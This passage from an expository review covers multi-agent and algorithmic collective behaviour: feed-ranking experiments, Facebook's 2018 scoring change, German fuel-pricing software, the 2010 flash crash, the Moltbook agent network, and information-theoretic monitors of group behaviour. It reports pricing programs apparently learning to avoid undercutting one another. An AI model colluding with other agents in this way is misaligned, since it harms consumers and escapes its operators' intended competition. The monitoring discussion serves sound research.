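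The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Descriptions of the algorithm differ. Kellogg Insight says it made extreme accounts less visible without judging content, while Northwestern University adds that it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The fall in toxicity would be expected if the algorithm penalised toxic posts directly, but if it acted only on accounts, the fall would show how much of the hostility in a feed comes from a few people.

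### Why the results differ

Differences in what each experiment changed explain some of the disagreement. A chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these changes could have cancelled each other out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, so their design included no other change that could offset the effect.

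The experiments also measured different attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events, where people may be easier to persuade, but not in feelings about the parties. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions immediately after each tweet, whereas the Meta experiments asked about general attitudes much later. A tweet can annoy a reader without changing their politics months later. On YouTube, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) found that different recommendations changed which videos people watched but had little effect on their opinions, although each session lasted only a few videos.

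A null result may also mean that a study had too few people to detect a small effect. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 21,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations. Surveying the same people before and after reduces that number, but it remains large. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that switching the algorithm on changed partisanship and affective polarisation combined by −0.004, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.03. This excludes a large effect on party feelings, but not one as small as Stray and colleagues found.

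People's intentions may also differ from their behaviour. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated feed. Engagement-based ranking led participants to overestimate how often others post moral and emotional political content, and this overestimate was linked to stronger intentions to post such content themselves. On Bluesky, where posting has an audience and takes effort, there was no significant change in posting.

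Differences between platforms and years are harder to assess. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different users, owners and algorithms, and nobody has run the same on-and-off experiment on both. Stray and colleagues used the same rankings on three platforms, but they changed the feeds on all three for each participant, so it is unclear which platform caused the change in attitudes.

### One person's feed and everyone's feed

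All the randomised feed experiments share a more basic limit. They change the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users, then compare these people with others on the same platform. Both groups' feeds draw on posts by creators who are still writing for the old ranking.

Suppose an angry post reaches 20% of users under the current ranking and a calm one 10%. Under a new ranking, an angry post would reach only 5% and a calm one still 10%. If a share *s* of users has the new ranking, an angry post reaches

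0.20 × (1 − *s*) + 0.05 × *s* = 0.20 − 0.15*s*

of all users. That is more than 10% as long as *s* is below two-thirds. In an experiment on 1% of users, anger still reaches 19.85%, and a creator who wants attention has no reason to change. If everyone had the new ranking, calm posts would reach twice as many people as angry ones, and creators would have a strong reason to switch. The small experiment measures how readers respond to a new selection of existing posts, and it would give the same answer whether or not creators would later adapt.

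Creators probably respond to such incentives. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes how people seek attention and status, and so repeat whatever an algorithm rewards. Stray and colleagues therefore expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did. Less polarised users also share less polarising content, which would improve their friends' feeds. Even in a small experiment, some of that benefit could reach the control group and make the measured difference too small.

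A platform-wide change could also do less good than a small test suggests. Creators did not know that a classifier was scoring posts for compassion and curiosity in a few thousand people's feeds. If the classifier ranked everyone's feeds, creators could learn to write posts that get high compassion scores, just as creators in the clickbait game add whatever tricks the ranking rewards. Randomising individuals doesn't show which of these responses would be larger, however many people take part.

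Audits can also miss effects that ranking has already had on the chronological feed. If engagement-based ranking had led every creator to write angrily, the chronological feed would contain as much anger as the ranked one, and an audit would find no amplification. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their chronological baseline reflects both creators' incentives and the accounts that the algorithm has led people to follow. Participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study had seven weeks to follow new accounts, so the study captured the algorithm's effect on whom people follow, but it did not capture the effect on creators.

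Simulated platforms can change every feed at once, but only for language-model agents. To do it with people, researchers would have to randomise whole communities, as the Music Lab randomised whole worlds. This takes far more participants, because members of a community resemble and influence each other. The effective sample size is about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where *n* is the number of people, *m* the size of each community and ρ the share of the variation in attitudes that lies between communities. With 10,000 people in 20 communities of 500 and a ρ of 0.05, the experiment is only as informative as one with about 385 independent people. The communities would also need their own creators, since someone who posts to all twenty would still write for the average ranking. The Music Lab avoided this difficulty because its 48 songs were fixed, so no band could change its music to suit the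 chart.

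## Observations of deployed systems

When a platform tests a new ranking on a small group of users, creators keep writing for the old one, so the test doesn't show how they would adapt. Companies sometimes change the rules for everyone, which lets researchers observe how real agents respond. The four cases in this section cover publishers, pricing software, trading programs and AI agents on their own social network.

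| Case | Agents | Reward | Suspected loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, from 2018 | The ranking program, publishers and political parties | Predicted interactions for the program, reach for the others | Posts that provoke comments reach more people, so publishers make more of them |
| German petrol stations, from 2017 | Pricing programs | Presumably profit | Each program reacts to the other's prices |
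| The flash crash, 2010 | Trading programs | Small profits per trade, or completing a large sale | Selling adds to trading volume, and higher volume speeds up selling |
| Moltbook, 2026 | Language-model agents | None formally, though votes are visible | Popular posts rise in the feed and attract more responses |

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal used internal documents to describe the scoring formula. A like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people involved were. A post that started an argument in the comments could therefore score far higher than one that many people liked.

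Publishers noticed the effects of the change. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook in 2018 that a divisive post about things white people say had done very well, while posts about animals and self-care struggled. According to an internal report from 2019, the social media team of one Polish party said the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. That reply addresses a broader claim than the one about how publishers and parties adapted. However, the party's estimate is self-reported, and Poland had two national votes in 2019, which would probably have led to more negative campaigning anyway. Comparing the same party's posts on Facebook and Twitter before and after the change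 would help show whether the increase came from the ranking change or the votes.

### Petrol prices in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, but not whether software set the price. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu therefore had to infer which stations had adopted pricing software after it became widely available in 2017. They looked for abrupt shifts in how often and by how much a station changed its price, and in how quickly it reacted to rivals (*Algorithmic collusion*, 2021).

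A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software just when its local market is becoming more profitable. The economists therefore used adoption across each station's brand to predict its own adoption. A decision at a brand's headquarters affects whether a station gets the software but should not depend on conditions in one town. The method still fails if the brand introduced something else that raised margins at the same time, such as a loyalty scheme.

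In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by about 9% at fuel stations with competitors but not at stations without any. In markets with two stations, they found no increase when only one adopted an algorithm. When both did, margins rose by 28%, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be an increase of just over 2 cents.

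Margins did not rise at stations without competitors. They should have risen there too if the software worked by predicting demand better or tracking costs more closely. The increase at other stations therefore seems to come from weaker competition, which fits the simulations of sellers that learn to set prices.

Margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues took the delay as a sign that the programs had gradually learned not to undercut each other. The programs probably did not learn as the simplest simulated sellers did, because those Q-learning sellers needed about 850,000 periods, and a station that changes its price ten times a day makes only 3,650 changes a year. The software may have learned from past data, or managers may have spent the year adjusting its settings.

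Prices alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, or to rule out a faulty demand model that both stations got from the same supplier. Researchers would also need to know which supplier each station used, what its program was set to maximise, and how the program reacted when a rival cut its price.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) presents its findings and those of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The report focuses on the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

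According to Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, the regulators attributed the crash to the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which tried to sell 75,000 contracts within 20 minutes on a day when markets were already nervous about Greek debt. Its program aimed to account for 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, regardless of price. Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. The regulators describe the following sequence:

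1. From 2:32 pm, high-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and built up larger positions than they wanted.
2. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold alongside the original seller, and the price fell by about 3%. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
3. From 2:45:13, the high-frequency programs rapidly bought from and resold to one another, in what the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. They traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, figures that the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) also relays.
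4. At 2:45:28, the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which the price began to recover.

If A sells a contract to B, B sells it to C and C sells it back to A, the market records three trades, although everyone holds what they held before. Waddell & Reed's program counted such trades as volume. With a target of 9% of volume, 27,000 traded contracts would have allowed it to sell about 2,430 more. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' report as saying that high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", where liquidity is how easily people can trade without moving the price.

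The regulators could also roughly compare the sale with an earlier one by the same firm. In that sale, the firm took more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, using methods that took account of price and time, and no crash followed. The speed of the later sale is therefore a plausible cause of the crash, although market conditions also differed between the two days.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that not everyone accepted this account. CME Group, which runs the exchange, pointed out that Waddell & Reed had sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising again. An analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* read the report as clearing the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) later concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by competing for the few remaining buyers.

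Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. A large sale can start a fall in prices, and programs with small limits on their holdings can then deepen it. Removing either the sale or the programs might have prevented the crash. American authorities later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but people still dispute how much his orders contributed. Nobody can test whether the crash would have happened without him, Waddell & Reed or the high-frequency traders.

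### How Moltbook compares with human platforms

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a version of Reddit for AI agents. The agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment, vote and earn karma, a score based on other agents' votes. They run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that OpenClaw wakes the agent at regular intervals. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

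Agents get no payment or training signal for taking part, but votes may still act as a reward. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, but their owners might have noticed the upvotes and told them to post more.

The fullest analysis, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), collected 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments by 184,909 active agents on Moltbook up to 6 October 2026. The researchers excluded 33,578 posts that spam programs had flooded, which made up 0.8% of posts but held about 10 million comments, roughly half the total. They then compared the agents' behaviour with findings from earlier studies of people.

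| Exponent | Moltbook | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post, for the most discussed posts | 2.22 | 1.7 to 1.9 (Reddit) |
| Subscribers per community | 2.40 | 1.86 (Reddit) |
| Growth of upvotes with number of comments | 0.79 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Growth of direct replies with number of comments | 1.03 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Growth in a post's comments as it ages | −1.23 | about −1 (Twitter) |

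The first two exponents describe how rare large values are. If the exponent is α, the number of posts with more than *x* comments is proportional to *x*^(1 − α). Raising the threshold *x* tenfold therefore leaves about one in 17 of the qualifying posts on Moltbook, compared with one in 6 for an exponent of 1.8. Both platforms have a few posts with very many comments, but such posts are rarer on Moltbook. Over the full eight months, a lognormal curve fits the Moltbook data better than this power law.

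Upvotes differ more clearly between Reddit and Moltbook. A post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only six times as many on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues have not yet explained this difference, but they ruled out downvotes (only 0.31% of all votes), the author's standing, contentious content, and votes that stop arriving before comments do.

As discussions on Moltbook gain comments, they get wider but hardly any deeper. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies is typically three comments and rarely more than seven. A discussion with ten times as many comments is only about 26% deeper. The relation between depth and width matches that on Reddit and Twitter, but De Marzo and colleagues found that on Moltbook it arises because depth barely changes. In a standard model of branching conversations, depth and width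 would both grow with the square root of the number of comments.

Attention to posts fades much as it does on Twitter. The percentage by which a post's comment total grows each half hour falls by a factor of about 17 when the post becomes ten times older. The curve for how long discussions last was nearly the same for posts from seven months. These results, like those on discussion trees, exclude posts with 100 or more comments, which contain about 62% of all comments.

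Different motives can produce similar curves. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied other agents that met on a public wiki without instructions to cooperate. The agents tended to choose pages in proportion to each page's share of recent activity. A model with only this copying and the creation of new pages reproduced the very unequal numbers of agents per page. Moltbook's hits could likewise arise from agents responding to whatever the feed shows them.

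### Moltbook's instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues, who studied the first 40 days, found less resemblance to human platforms. Only 3.3% of commenting links between agents were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. The author of the post never commented in 91.4% of discussions, and no comment received a reply in 85.6%. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with 25 or more comments were completely flat, but most discussions are much smaller, so the two findings are compatible.

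The agents' checklist explains these patterns. Until about 1 March, it included no instruction to check their own posts for replies or to upvote. Every example of how to post used the community "general", which received 63% of all posts. Behaviour that follows directly from these instructions is not emergent, and neither is much of the segregation on the simulated platform.

Changes to the instructions provide some evidence. When Moltbook told agents not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. On 8 February, it limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day, and their average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. The second result is unsurprising, since the limit blocked further actions. All agents also received the new rules at about the same time, so Zerhoudi and colleagues could only compare behaviour before and after each change. The site was also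 changing quickly for other reasons during this period.

The evidence that a missing instruction explains the voting pattern is weaker. After the checklist told agents to upvote what they enjoyed, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly. The researchers had just four days of data after the change. The missing instruction also can't easily explain why upvotes grow more slowly than discussion size. If agents were less inclined to vote, every post would get fewer upvotes, but a post with ten times as many comments would still get ten times as many upvotes.

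### Human control of Moltbook agents

People influence Moltbook agents even without writing their posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Early on, a security flaw also let people post under any agent's name. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

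Zerhoudi and colleagues found instead that nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents were linked to only one. The two findings cover different groups, since most registered agents never posted. One account per agent also doesn't prove one person per agent, because a person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a description.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours scores about 1.06. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

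Irregular timing, however, is a poor sign of human control. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent's timing may vary because it responds to a mention, retries a failed request or stops when its owner's laptop is off. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents still active near the end of their study, counting both posts and comments. They found that 99 had irregular timing, though many acted less than a minute apart, far too fast for a person.

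Moltbook also changed the suggested interval from four hours to half an hour during Li's study. A fully automated agent with 10 four-hour gaps followed by 100 half-hour gaps would score 1.2, so Li's test would classify it as human-influenced.

Li's best-known conclusion is that people started the trends that made Moltbook famous, such as a joke religion about crustaceans and manifestos against humanity. None of the six trends began with an agent whose timing was clearly regular, but Li could classify the timing of only four of the agents that started them. Four agents picked at random from those Li could classify would all fall outside the regular group about half the time.

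Li also cites the site's shutdown in early February as confirmation, but gives conflicting accounts of whether irregular or regular agents returned first. Li did not have a set of posts whose origin, human or automated, was known. Some of the trends may well have been human jokes, but the timing evidence does not establish that they were.

Other tests gave much lower estimates. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied two methods to 10,659 agents. One flagged 8.8% of them as possibly under human control, and the other flagged 20.1%. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) concludes that the available data are not enough to determine whether a given agent is autonomous, human-directed or human-operated. De Marzo and colleagues reasonably argue that people could not have written millions of comments by hand, but this doesn't show how much owners' instructions shaped the comments.

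Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026, and Moltbook's team joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook the Reddit style platform built for AI agents*, Meta valued Moltbook's registry, which ties agents to verified owners. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) found no visible break in activity around the purchase.

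The site was still running in October, with about 10,000 new posts a day. The number of weekly active agents had peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and then fallen by more than 90%. Only a few dozen new agents were joining each day.

### What observation adds and lacks

These cases involve real money, elections and reputations, and far larger populations than most experiments can include. They also last longer. A seven-week experiment with pricing software would have ended before an increase in margins that took a year to begin.

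The main weakness of these observations is that most lack a comparison group. Only the petrol study compared adopters with similar businesses that had not adopted, and it had to infer which businesses were adopters. Facebook and Moltbook changed the rules for everyone, and the flash crash was a single event.

Access to rewards and code varied. The regulators could inspect individual trading records, but outsiders learned Facebook's weights mainly from leaked documents. Moltbook's checklist was public, while the owners' instructions were mostly private. The economists who studied the petrol stations' prices had no access to the code of the stations' programs.

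Operators could fill some of these gaps by introducing changes at random times in different places. A fuel company could do this town by town, since stations far apart seldom compete. On Moltbook, giving a new checklist to a random half of the agents would work less well, because both halves read and respond to the same feed.

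## Detecting collective behaviour

Economists identified the rise in German petrol margins only afterwards, from public price records. To notice such a pattern sooner, an observer needs to measure how a group's behaviour differs from that of its members acting separately. Information-theoretic measures are one way to do this, and simpler checks on correlation, variance and recovery from shocks can catch patterns they miss.

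### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a trader's move today always reveals whether the market will rise or fall tomorrow, and both are equally likely, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the move gives no information about the market's direction, the mutual information is 0.

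With two sources, how the information is divided between them also matters. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two letters. If one contains an encrypted message and the other the key, a reader needs both to learn anything, and the information is synergistic. If both contain the same plain message, the information is redundant. Information that only one letter contains is unique.

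Williams and Beer turned this idea into a formal method in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the total information is

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The information from X₁ alone is the redundant part plus the part unique to X₁, and likewise for X₂. That gives three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts separately. They often set the redundant part equal to the smaller of the amounts that X₁ and X₂ each provide alone.

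Suppose an alarm sounds only if two agents both press a button, and each presses it half the time, independently of the other. Together, the two actions determine whether the alarm sounds and carry 0.81 bits of information about it. Each action alone carries 0.31 bits. The redundant part is therefore 0.31 bits, the unique parts are 0, and the remaining 0.50 bits are synergistic.

### A score for the whole group

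For larger groups, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, proposed a score that is much easier to calculate. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend it as a first screen for AI systems. The observer chooses a group variable V, such as the average price, and calculates

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V next)

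The score is how well the group variable predicts its own future, minus the sum of how well each agent's current state Xₖ predicts that future. A positive score means the group variable predicts more than the total for the agents taken one at a time.

In a simple example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 in every round. In half of all runs their choices always match (such as 00, 11, 11, 00), and in the other half they always differ (such as 01, 10, 10, 01), but each agent's choices look like coin tosses. If V is the parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is even or odd, its current value perfectly predicts its next value, which gives 1 bit of information. Neither agent's choice alone gives any information about the next parity, so the score is 1 − 0 = +1.

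In a group of ten agents that copy one another, all ten might keep choosing 0 in half of all runs and 1 in the other half. The common choice carries 1 bit of information about its own future, but each agent's choice carries the same bit, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

| Group | Group variable | Its own prediction | Sum over agents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents with stable parity | Parity | 1 | 0 | +1 |
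| Ten agents that copy one another | The common choice | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| Ten agents that copy one choice and keep a stable parity in another | Both | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| Two agents that never interact, each repeating its own first coin toss | Number of 1s | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

Herding is redundancy, so a test for synergy alone misses it, even when it is harmful. Herding can also hide synergy, as in the third group, which has the same stable parity as the first but a score of −8. Rosas and colleagues therefore treat a negative score as inconclusive.

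A positive score doesn't prove that agents interact either. The agents in the last row never interact, but the previous total predicts their total better than either agent's choice does.

*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the repeated subtraction of shared information. The simplest correction adds back *n* − 1 times the information that all *n* agents share. In the table, this raises the second score from −9 to 0 and the third from −8 to +1, which reveals the hidden parity. It raised the average score from −1.39 to +0.66 in a simulated flock of ten birds that circled rigidly, and the score from −0.01 to +0.98 in real schools of ten fish.

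Pure copying still scores only 0 after the correction, so an observer worried about herding has to report the redundancy as well. The size of the correction also matters, because the rigid flock scored lower than a looser flock with the simplest correction but higher with the full one.

Riedl and Rosas argue that behaviour is emergent only if it involves synergistic information. Their criterion is narrower than the definition used here in that it excludes an unplanned herd that forms through imitation. It is also broader in that two agents explicitly instructed to keep their parity stable would still score +1.

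### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The only feedback is whether the total was too high or too low. The agents don't know one another's guesses or the size of the group.

Suppose ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to 254. If every agent guesses 25, the total is 250, which is too low. If they all move to 26, the total is 260, which is too high. Agents that all react in the same way can alternate between these totals forever. They succeed if, for example, six stay at 25 and four move to 26.

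Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- **Plain.** The agents get the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- **Persona.** Each agent also gets a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **Persona and others.** Each agent also gets an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Riedl used the group's error (its total minus the target) as the group variable. He classed each error and each agent's guess as high or low, so the group variable could carry at most 1 bit. After corrections for time trends and chance, the score was significantly above zero with all three prompts, but the median across groups was only 0.07 bits.

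When each group was tested separately, about 3.5% had a score that was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. A test that pooled all the groups was still highly significant, which can happen if many groups fall somewhat short of significance. The score could therefore detect a tendency across hundreds of groups, but it would be poor at detecting one in a single group.

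A second test needs no group variable. It measures how much synergistic information two agents' current guesses carry about the pair's next guesses, and takes the median over all pairs. About 32% of groups showed significant synergy on this test (37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the third prompt). When Riedl used three categories instead of two and subtracted the behaviour of simple agents that search without coordinating, synergy remained significant only with the third prompt. The comparison between prompts therefore depends on choices in the analysis.

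The third prompt had a clearer effect on alignment. The current guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error better than chance only with that prompt, and adding the third agent to the best pair barely improved the prediction. Agents also differed more consistently from one another, with some regularly guessing higher than others.

Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better (*p* = 0.014 for the interaction). This makes sense in the game, because agents need a common aim but must not all make the same adjustment. Successful groups stop early and leave less data, so Riedl measured both quantities over the first ten rounds and reweighted the sample to allow for the roughly 23% of groups that had already finished. The link is a correlation in a single game. A separate test of whether the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy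 was not quite significant (*p* = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and found evidence of synergy in most of them, though groups running on the small Llama 3.1 8B rarely solved the game. Qwen3 agents often got stuck in their reasoning when the feedback seemed contradictory. An agent might learn that 8 was too low and 9 too high, but not conclude that the other agents had changed their guesses.

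### What the score leaves open

Researchers don't agree on how to define redundancy, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that some of the properties researchers want cannot all hold for three or more sources. One is that no part should be negative. Another implies that two independent sources have no redundant information about a target that simply combines them.

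The choice of definition for synergy can change a practical conclusion. In the alarm example, the usual definition gives 0.50 bits. Riedl and Rosas describe another definition, which counts only information about the alarm that could be disclosed without revealing anything about either agent's action. It gives 0.31 bits.

The two agents that never interact are a more serious case. Each agent's choice carries 1 bit of information about the pair's next choices, and the two choices together carry 2 bits. Under the usual definition, 1 bit is redundant and none is unique to either agent, which leaves 1 bit of synergy despite the lack of interaction. Definitions that treat independent sources as having nothing in common give 0 bits of synergy. Riedl's pairwise test used definitions of the usual kind, so its results depend heavily on the comparison with shuffled data.

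The computation also grows steeply with the number of agents. A full decomposition has 4 parts for two agents, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. The practical score needs only 11 terms for ten agents. Testing pairs is also manageable, but it would miss three agents that keep a stable parity among themselves while every pair looks random.

An observer who uses the practical score has to guess which group variable matters. In the first example, the score is +1 if the observer tracks parity but only 0.07 if the observer tracks whether at least one agent chose 1, although the agents behave the same in both cases. The score can also miss settled patterns, because a variable that never changes in the available data carries no information. If the observer had only one run of the ten copying agents, every term would be 0, and so would the score.

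None of these quantities measures harm. The score is the same whether a 1 means keeping prices high or pulling over for an ambulance, so someone who knows the group's purpose has to judge whether the behaviour is harmful.

### Group size and comparison groups

Before deployment, developers can run a system with different numbers of agents, up to the number they expect in use. Researchers have tested this check on language models more directly than most other checks. In the naming game, for example, some biases appeared or reversed only in larger groups. Riedl ran 7,150 preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, and each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, the odds for 15 agents are about 37% of those for three.

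A change with group size can be mistaken for a change in coordination if the task also becomes harder. Agents that always guess the same number as one another can hit only targets that are multiples of the group size, which is one target in three for three agents but one in 15 for 15 agents. Some of the decline in Riedl's game could therefore occur without any change in how the agents coordinate. Running simple, identical agents at each size would show how much of the decline comes from the harder task.

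Shuffled records provide another comparison. Swapping guesses among agents within each round keeps the group's total but removes stable roles, so any pattern that disappears after the swap must have depended on who made which guess. Shuffling the order of rounds breaks the links between past and future. Both shuffles also help with small samples, which make information estimates too high. With 20 rounds and two categories per agent, two pairs of agents would appear to share roughly 0.3 bits even if the pairs behaved independently of each other.

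However, shuffling can remove too much. In the main comparison, Riedl shuffled blocks of two rounds, keeping all agents' rounds together. This breaks about half of each agent's links to its own previous round, so steady habits could make the original record score higher than the shuffled one even if the agents didn't interact. Shifting each agent's record by a different number of rounds would preserve those habits and disrupt only the timing between agents.

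An even better comparison uses separate agents. In the guessing game, researchers could give each agent recorded feedback from a different group, so that it still receives "too high" and "too low" but no longer affects the others. Any remaining synergy would come from the agents' habits or the way the score works.

Mi and colleagues used an agent response map on simulated prey to show which surroundings make a single agent turn. The map could help explain a pattern after these comparisons have shown that one exists.

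### Correlation, concentration and variance

Correlation between agents' actions can reveal the herding that a synergy test misses. Even a correlation too small to notice in any one pair can matter in a large group. If *n* agents each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is

*n*σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.05 between each pair, the variance of the total is almost six times what it would be if the agents were independent. Detecting that correlation by watching a single pair would take about 3,100 observations for an 80% chance of success. The increase in the variance of the total would be obvious much sooner, provided the observer knew how much the total varied when agents acted independently.

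False alarms usually come from shared causes. Petrol stations raise prices together when oil becomes more expensive, and traders respond to the same news. Observers can subtract the effect of a shared cause they have measured, but they can't distinguish the effect of a hidden one from imitation. Swapping in a different agent or cutting the connection between agents gives better evidence. For example, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained sellers with different partners, and prices fell.

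The Gini coefficient and the share held by the largest few agents can reveal concentration, but both give false alarms when numbers are small. For example, reposts on Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform would have been quite unequal by chance alone. An alarm should therefore depend on how far the measure is from a random baseline, not on a fixed threshold.

Some systems also have more specific warning signs. In the flash crash, trading among high-frequency programs surged while their combined holdings barely changed. A monitor that compared trading volume with changes in holdings could have flagged this as it happened. But regulators found the pattern by studying a crash they already knew about. Researchers would have to run such a monitor on thousands of ordinary trading days to find out how many false alarms it would raise.

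### Early-warning signs

Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a sudden change, an effect known as critical slowing down. A simple model shows why this might give a warning. Suppose a group's distance from its usual state follows the rule

next distance = *a* × current distance + random shock

| *a* | Steps for the effect of a shock to halve | Variance, if the shocks have variance 1 | Correlation between successive values |
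|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 | 0.99 |

At *a* = 1, the group no longer returns to its usual state. As *a* approaches 1, both the variance and the correlation between successive values rise, so an observer could in principle anticipate the change without knowing its cause.

This warning may not appear in systems of learning agents. When drivers choose between two roads, the system becomes unstable through overshooting, as *a* approaches −1. Variance still rises, but the correlation between successive days falls towards −1, so a detector based on rising correlation would miss the approaching instability.

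A test on beehives shows how hard the method is to use, even in a system that might suit it. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed temperature in ten Italian hives. Five had severe mite infestations and collapsed, while the other five were treated and survived. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a collapsing hive gets a stronger warning than a surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

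With readings every 20 minutes, rising variance scored 0.53 and rising correlation scored 0.38. A simple fall in average temperature scored highest, at 0.66, though ten hives are too few for a precise estimate. Even with the best threshold for the temperature fall, the researchers' rule raised a warning in all five hives that survived.

Mathematical models of bee colonies do slow down before they collapse, so the expected effect exists in theory. In simulations, however, a year of data never gave a lasting, statistically significant warning. With 10,000 days of data, it took about 1,600 days. Proverbio and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor results in real hives:

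- Hives cool in autumn whether or not they are about to collapse.
- An infestation may worsen too quickly for the gradual change that the theory assumes.
- Temperature has slow random swings that can obscure the signal.
- Temperature is only a rough guide to the strength of a colony.

False alarms can also occur in a system that is not approaching a sudden change. Suppose a leader's distance from its usual state follows the rule above with *a* = 0.5. A follower obeys the same rule, but also adds *k* times the leader's distance at each step. As *k* rises from 0 to 1, the follower's variance rises from 1.3 to 4.3 and the correlation between its successive values from 0.5 to 0.71. Yet no value of *k* makes the pair unstable, because the follower never affects the leader.

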